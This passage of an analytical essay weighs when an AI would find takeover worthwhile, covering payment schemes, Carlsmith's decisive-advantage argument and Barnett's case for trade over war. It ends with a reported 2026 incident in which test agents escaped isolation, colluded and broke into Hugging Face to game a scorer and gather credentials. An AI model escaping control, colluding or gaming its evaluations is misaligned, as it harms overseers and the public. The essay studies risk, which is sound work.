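If training shapes goals, developers could aim for goals that make takeover not worthwhile even if they fail to instil the values they intended. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources and then paying them for their work. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Payment raises *B* in the inequality, and an AI that rebels and fails forfeits the payment.

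Paying a risk-neutral AI wouldn't work. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible and had a 50% chance of taking over, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill suggest aiming instead for a utility function such as

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first and then flattens out just below 1. Suppose that the AI gives takeover a 50% chance and thinks that people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it $394. The payment has a utility of about 0.9805, and 51% of that is slightly more than 0.5. The whole universe has a utility of at most 1, and 50% of that is at most 0.5. The AI takes the money, which at a discount rate of 10% a year comes to about ten cents a day.

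This AI always wants more, so Yudkowsky and Soares would be right to call its preference insatiable, but it still wouldn't gamble $394 for the universe. An open-ended preference makes takeover attractive at modest odds only if the AI values vast resources far more than small amounts.

The AI doesn't have to be so risk-averse. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it would be close to risk-neutral about bets of $1,000, but about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, would buy its cooperation on the same terms. An AI that is too risk-averse, however, might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment that it isn't sure it will receive.

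Whether training can produce a risk-averse AI is less clear. Developers can't offer it a real chance to take over the world during training, so they would have to rely on its behaviour in small gambles carrying over to an enormous one. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but they admit that even the largest of these is far smaller than what a takeover would offer. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also fake risk aversion until developers deployed it.

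Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from goals that an AI may have picked up by accident. For example, an AI might want a high score on each task, and developers could give it one as long as they didn't catch it doing anything dangerous. If all its unintended preferences were that easy to satisfy, and developers offered to satisfy them to 99%, the AI would attempt takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that developers would keep the deal.

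The risk is that the AI also has an ambition that developers can't satisfy by granting it a small amount of resources. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, then once the easy part is satisfied, the ambitious part will drive most of what it does next. Redwood Research adds that such an AI would still have a much stronger reason to avoid getting caught than a purely ambitious one, since it would lose everything the developers had granted it. This deterrent protects people only while the AI thinks it might fail.

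Little experimental evidence exists so far on what AI systems would accept. In tests described in the Redwood post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own when offered payments. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it completed the task, and in the other it refused to choose. An AI might answer this way because it wants nothing, which would make it hard to pay, or because it is hiding what it wants.

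Both schemes also work only if the AI is less sure that it would win than that it would be paid. If it put its chance of taking over at 99.9% and the chance that the developers would pay at 99%, no sum would satisfy even Thornley and MacAskill's risk-averse AI. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to make deals with weaker systems first, including earlier versions of the same AI that can't be sure that an apparent chance to take over isn't a test. Developers could pay those systems to reveal that their goals are misaligned and to help with research on aligning their successors.

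## Will more capable AI make takeover cheap enough?

Grace's main objection is that taking control would be too hard to be worthwhile, so her opponents can accept what she says about romance and Amazon and still argue that takeover will get easier. Later AI systems might easily manage a takeover that would be hopeless for an earlier one.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue along these lines, although they never answer her takeover section directly. Grace had asked about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. They think it makes little sense to ask whether such a system could take over the world, because people will keep building more capable systems until some can disempower humanity.

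Jenner and Treutlein give two reasons to expect this. Some things people want, such as preventing all diseases, are very hard to achieve. Other aims get harder because of competition. One of Grace's examples of a job for AI was helping the Democrats win an election. Jenner and Treutlein allow that a system might do this by placing advertisements extremely well, without being dangerous. But if the other party had a similar system, the Democrats would need a better one.

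An objective that all of humanity has failed to achieve also requires an approach that nobody has found. Jenner and Treutlein expect most such approaches to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Safe approaches should exist too, but Jenner and Treutlein say nobody yet knows how to make a system stick to them when the objective is hard enough.

Grace had pointed out that economic incentives could also push the other way. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people probably won't build a system they know will cause a disaster, but they worry that people won't know. Things might get worse too slowly for anyone to notice, or the methods that keep AI systems under control might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

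In the takeover inequality, greater ability raises *p*, the chance of success, and lowers *C*, the cost of trying. But it can also raise *B*, the value of the best alternative, because a system that could outwit every government could presumably also run a very successful business. Suppose a more capable successor to the nearly satisfied agent has a 99% chance of taking over, at a cost of 0.001, but can achieve 99.5% of its goal without attempting takeover. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the attempt would need more than a 99.6% chance of success to be worthwhile, so takeover is still the worse choice. For a resource-hungry agent whose best alternative had risen to 5% of its goal, anything above a 5.1% chance would be enough. Jenner and Treutlein give good reasons to expect takeover to get easier, but these don't show that it will become the best plan for most goals.

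### When success is almost certain

Carlsmith fills in the missing step when he reconstructs the classic argument for AI risk, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It concerns a superintelligent agent with a decisive strategic advantage in a rather strong sense: the agent could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Rearranging the takeover inequality shows why this matters:

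(1 − *p*)(*S* − *F*) + *C* < *S* − *B*

The left side is the expected loss from failure plus *C*, the downside of the attempt itself. The right side is what the agent gains from control, compared with its best alternative. If success is nearly certain, the expected loss is close to zero. If many routes are open, the agent can probably find one it doesn't mind taking, so *C* is small too. Even a slight preference for having control is then enough to make the agent choose takeover, which is how Bostrom's AI could take over the world for the sake of one paperclip.

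This is a real answer to Grace. It assumes only as much instrumental convergence as she conceded, and adds the premise that an AI would give up almost nothing by taking over. Where that premise holds, her doubt mostly disappears. An exception would be an agent that objects to humans losing power. Having many routes to takeover might let it avoid lying or killing, but they all end with humans out of power, so an agent that disliked this enough would reject every one.

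The conclusion weakens quickly once success is uncertain. Suppose that success is again worth 1 and failure 0, that an agent can expect 0.98 without attempting takeover, and that the attempt uses no resources. Takeover is worthwhile at a 99% chance of success, which gives an expected value of 0.99, but not at a 95% chance, which gives 0.95.

Having fewer routes to takeover has a similar effect. If an AI could succeed only by hacking data centres or lying to people, developers could focus on making it averse to those things, and Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training might be enough.

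Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities grew extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have worked on cybersecurity and tested the monitoring, and some might be watching the new system. Rival developers' systems would be improving rapidly too. He also finds it unclear how much advantage superintelligence would give an agent over large numbers of fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat better than humans.

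### Does the threshold move?

A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's post made a related objection. Some AI system would be capable enough to take over the world of 2022, the commenter argued, but the world will change as AI improves. People will get better at controlling AI systems and may enlist some systems to keep others in check.

The commenter compared AI systems with soldiers. Weapons have made each soldier far more powerful, and the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 men. Yet no single soldier today could take over even a small city. Soldiers can do more by acting together, but many coups fail because people who plan to break their promises have trouble trusting each other.

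One of the two authors agreed that their post had not dealt with this well. The author expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to handle it, so a lot would depend on whether people could use AI systems to supervise others, which nobody knew how to do well enough. The author added that society would have no time to adapt if AI capabilities rose very quickly. Someone who thinks such a rapid rise is 40% likely can give at most a 60% chance that AI systems will continue to work within human institutions.

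Carlsmith adds that people who rely on AI systems to check one another are vulnerable to all of them. The systems might join forces, or each might stop following instructions for its own reasons. He calls this a "global vulnerability condition," in which humans keep their power only because AI systems don't choose to take it or because active efforts to stop them succeed. He thinks the default path to superintelligence leads to this condition, even if no single system ever gets a decisive strategic advantage.

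But a takeover by many systems needs more explaining than a takeover by one. Each system must have goals that favour a takeover. If the systems work together, they have to prefer a coalition against humans to one that includes some humans. If they act separately, they have to act close enough in time that people can't deal with them one by one.

The inequality also leaves out the possibility of waiting. An AI that judges takeover too risky this year might cooperate until it is stronger. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay expected systems in this position to choose plans that look benign but give them an advantage. The risk of failure may therefore only delay an attempt, unless defences keep up with the AI's abilities.

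### Would trade pay better?

Matthew Barnett, commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* in July 2024, argued that an AI might do better without violence. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and lawfully buy a huge number of them. Barnett considered war wasteful by comparison. Other AI systems would have reasons to resist an AI that tried to take over, and somebody might discover the plan too early. He also thought that any war for the world would probably be between mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems.

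He added that the opposing argument proves too much, because if powerful agents with different values always had reason to seize control by force, history would contain far more attempts. Almost everyone on Earth has different values from Barnett, but they haven't violently disempowered him.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied that the drawbacks and risks Barnett listed were reasons takeover might not be easy, whereas Carlsmith's reconstruction assumes it would be *very* easy. Barnett answered that his point was instead that even small drawbacks can outweigh the benefit of takeover if compromise offers nearly as much, and that the benefit of takeover relative to compromise may shrink as takeover gets easier.

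A simple bargaining example shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war for all the world's resources, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of those resources by fighting. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, war is worth 85% to it, so it would do better to accept 90% without a fight. Humans would also be better off, because they would keep 10%, while war is worth only 5% to them. As the AI's chance of winning rises, so does the share it can get by agreement, so *B* rises along with *p*, as Barnett's argument requires.

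But humans in this example keep only a tenth of the world's resources, and they keep that much only if both sides can trust the agreement. The argument gives more reason to think an AI might not start a war than to think people would stay in charge.

Kokotajlo also replied that people should worry about more than violent or unlawful takeovers. AI systems might invent an ideology so infectious that people submit to them and accept starvation to support the robot economy. Or they might bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution from self-replicating factories, then spread the factories across the ocean floor and boil the oceans. Barnett objected that this would be violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo replaced the bribes with legal lobbying, and pointed out that people don't call coal companies violent for slowly melting the ice caps.

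His example of AI systems that spread an ideology to gain power is a direct reply to Grace. They gain control with little effort because nobody resists, so takeover needn't take as much effort as a war. In his factory example, the systems may have no interest in control at all. They aim only to build more factories, and people die from the heat. This doesn't show that takeover is worthwhile, but it undermines her Amazon scenario, in which systems that reject takeover as not worth the effort do only moderate harm.

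Barnett conceded that his argument didn't cover a lawful and peaceful transfer of control, which he didn't think would be very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt was more worried about this in the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He imagined AI systems using legitimate means to reduce people's rights and then their numbers, until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve.

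Erich Grunewald pointed out in the same discussion that violence was dangerous for early humans too, and that they often fought one another, but they were still largely responsible for the Neanderthals' extinction. Barnett agreed that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out in this way, but denied that it happens by default whenever two populations have different values. One extinction can't establish a default, but it does show that the dangers of conflict don't always protect the weaker side.

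### Losing control without a takeover

In the comments on *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, a co-author suggested that a compact argument for existential risk could leave out deliberate takeover. AI systems might kill nobody and, as far as anyone could tell, obey the law. Humans would still formally own the whole economy, but they would find it increasingly hard to get the outcomes they wanted, and they might not notice for a while.

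The commenter who had raised the moving threshold wasn't sure that this would be worse than the present. People already live among corporations and states that can outsmart them, and clever marketing sometimes gets them to buy a bad product, yet they are much better off than people were in the Stone Age. The author replied that the trend might reverse, because pursuing a rough measure of what people want can help them up to a point and then start to harm them. For example, some AI systems might become superhumanly persuasive while others protected people from advertisements and wrote honest reviews, and it is unclear whether these effects would balance out.

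This danger doesn't depend on takeover being the best plan for any AI system, so humans could lose control even if Grace is right about incentives. That also means the danger doesn't answer her doubt. It supports the third step of the basic case, which always allowed for AI systems gaining power gradually, but not the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seize power.

### The Hugging Face break-in

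In July 2026, some AI agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills under reduced safeguards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Two of the investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

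The agents wanted to pass a test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to get the answers by cheating, but believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that this was outside their task, but more than 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in.

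A limited goal doesn't stop an agent from breaking the rules when honest work gets it nowhere and it has an easy opportunity. Passing a test, for example, is a goal with a ceiling and a short horizon. But if the task is impossible, the agent gets nothing by honest means, and a failed break-in leaves it no worse off by its own standards than giving up would. When *B* and *F* are equal in this way, the minimum chance of success that makes a break-in worth trying is *C*/(*S* − *F*), so an agent with little reluctance to break the rules needs only a small chance.

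OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, none of the company's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits the explanation above, since agents that could pass honestly may have had little reason to look for another way. However, they may also have finished before they found the board.

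OpenAI also reports that its version of the test never checked how agents had got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. These agents greatly overestimated what they had to gain. The takeover inequality uses an agent's own estimates, so if takeover is a bad plan, that will only restrain an AI system that knows it.

The agents' cooperation is some evidence against the comparison with coups. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They sometimes got in each other's way, but distrust didn't stop hundreds of them from working together. But they had very similar aims, and one model carried out most of the attack. Systems with different goals might find it harder to cooperate.

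Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was judging by the number of agents and their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She imagined agents establishing a hidden presence inside an AI company, bringing in more capable successors and eventually controlling the company's work. A reader suggested that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This reading is more modest, but it is also what instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI found that some agents had even stopped thinking about their own tasks and begun to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

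Still, breaking into one company is much easier than taking over the world, and these agents had little to lose. Their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if the attempt had been much harder or if failure had meant losing something they valued. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm. Because the break-in was an accident rather than an experiment, nobody varied the penalty for failure or the rewards of honest work to see when the agents would stop.
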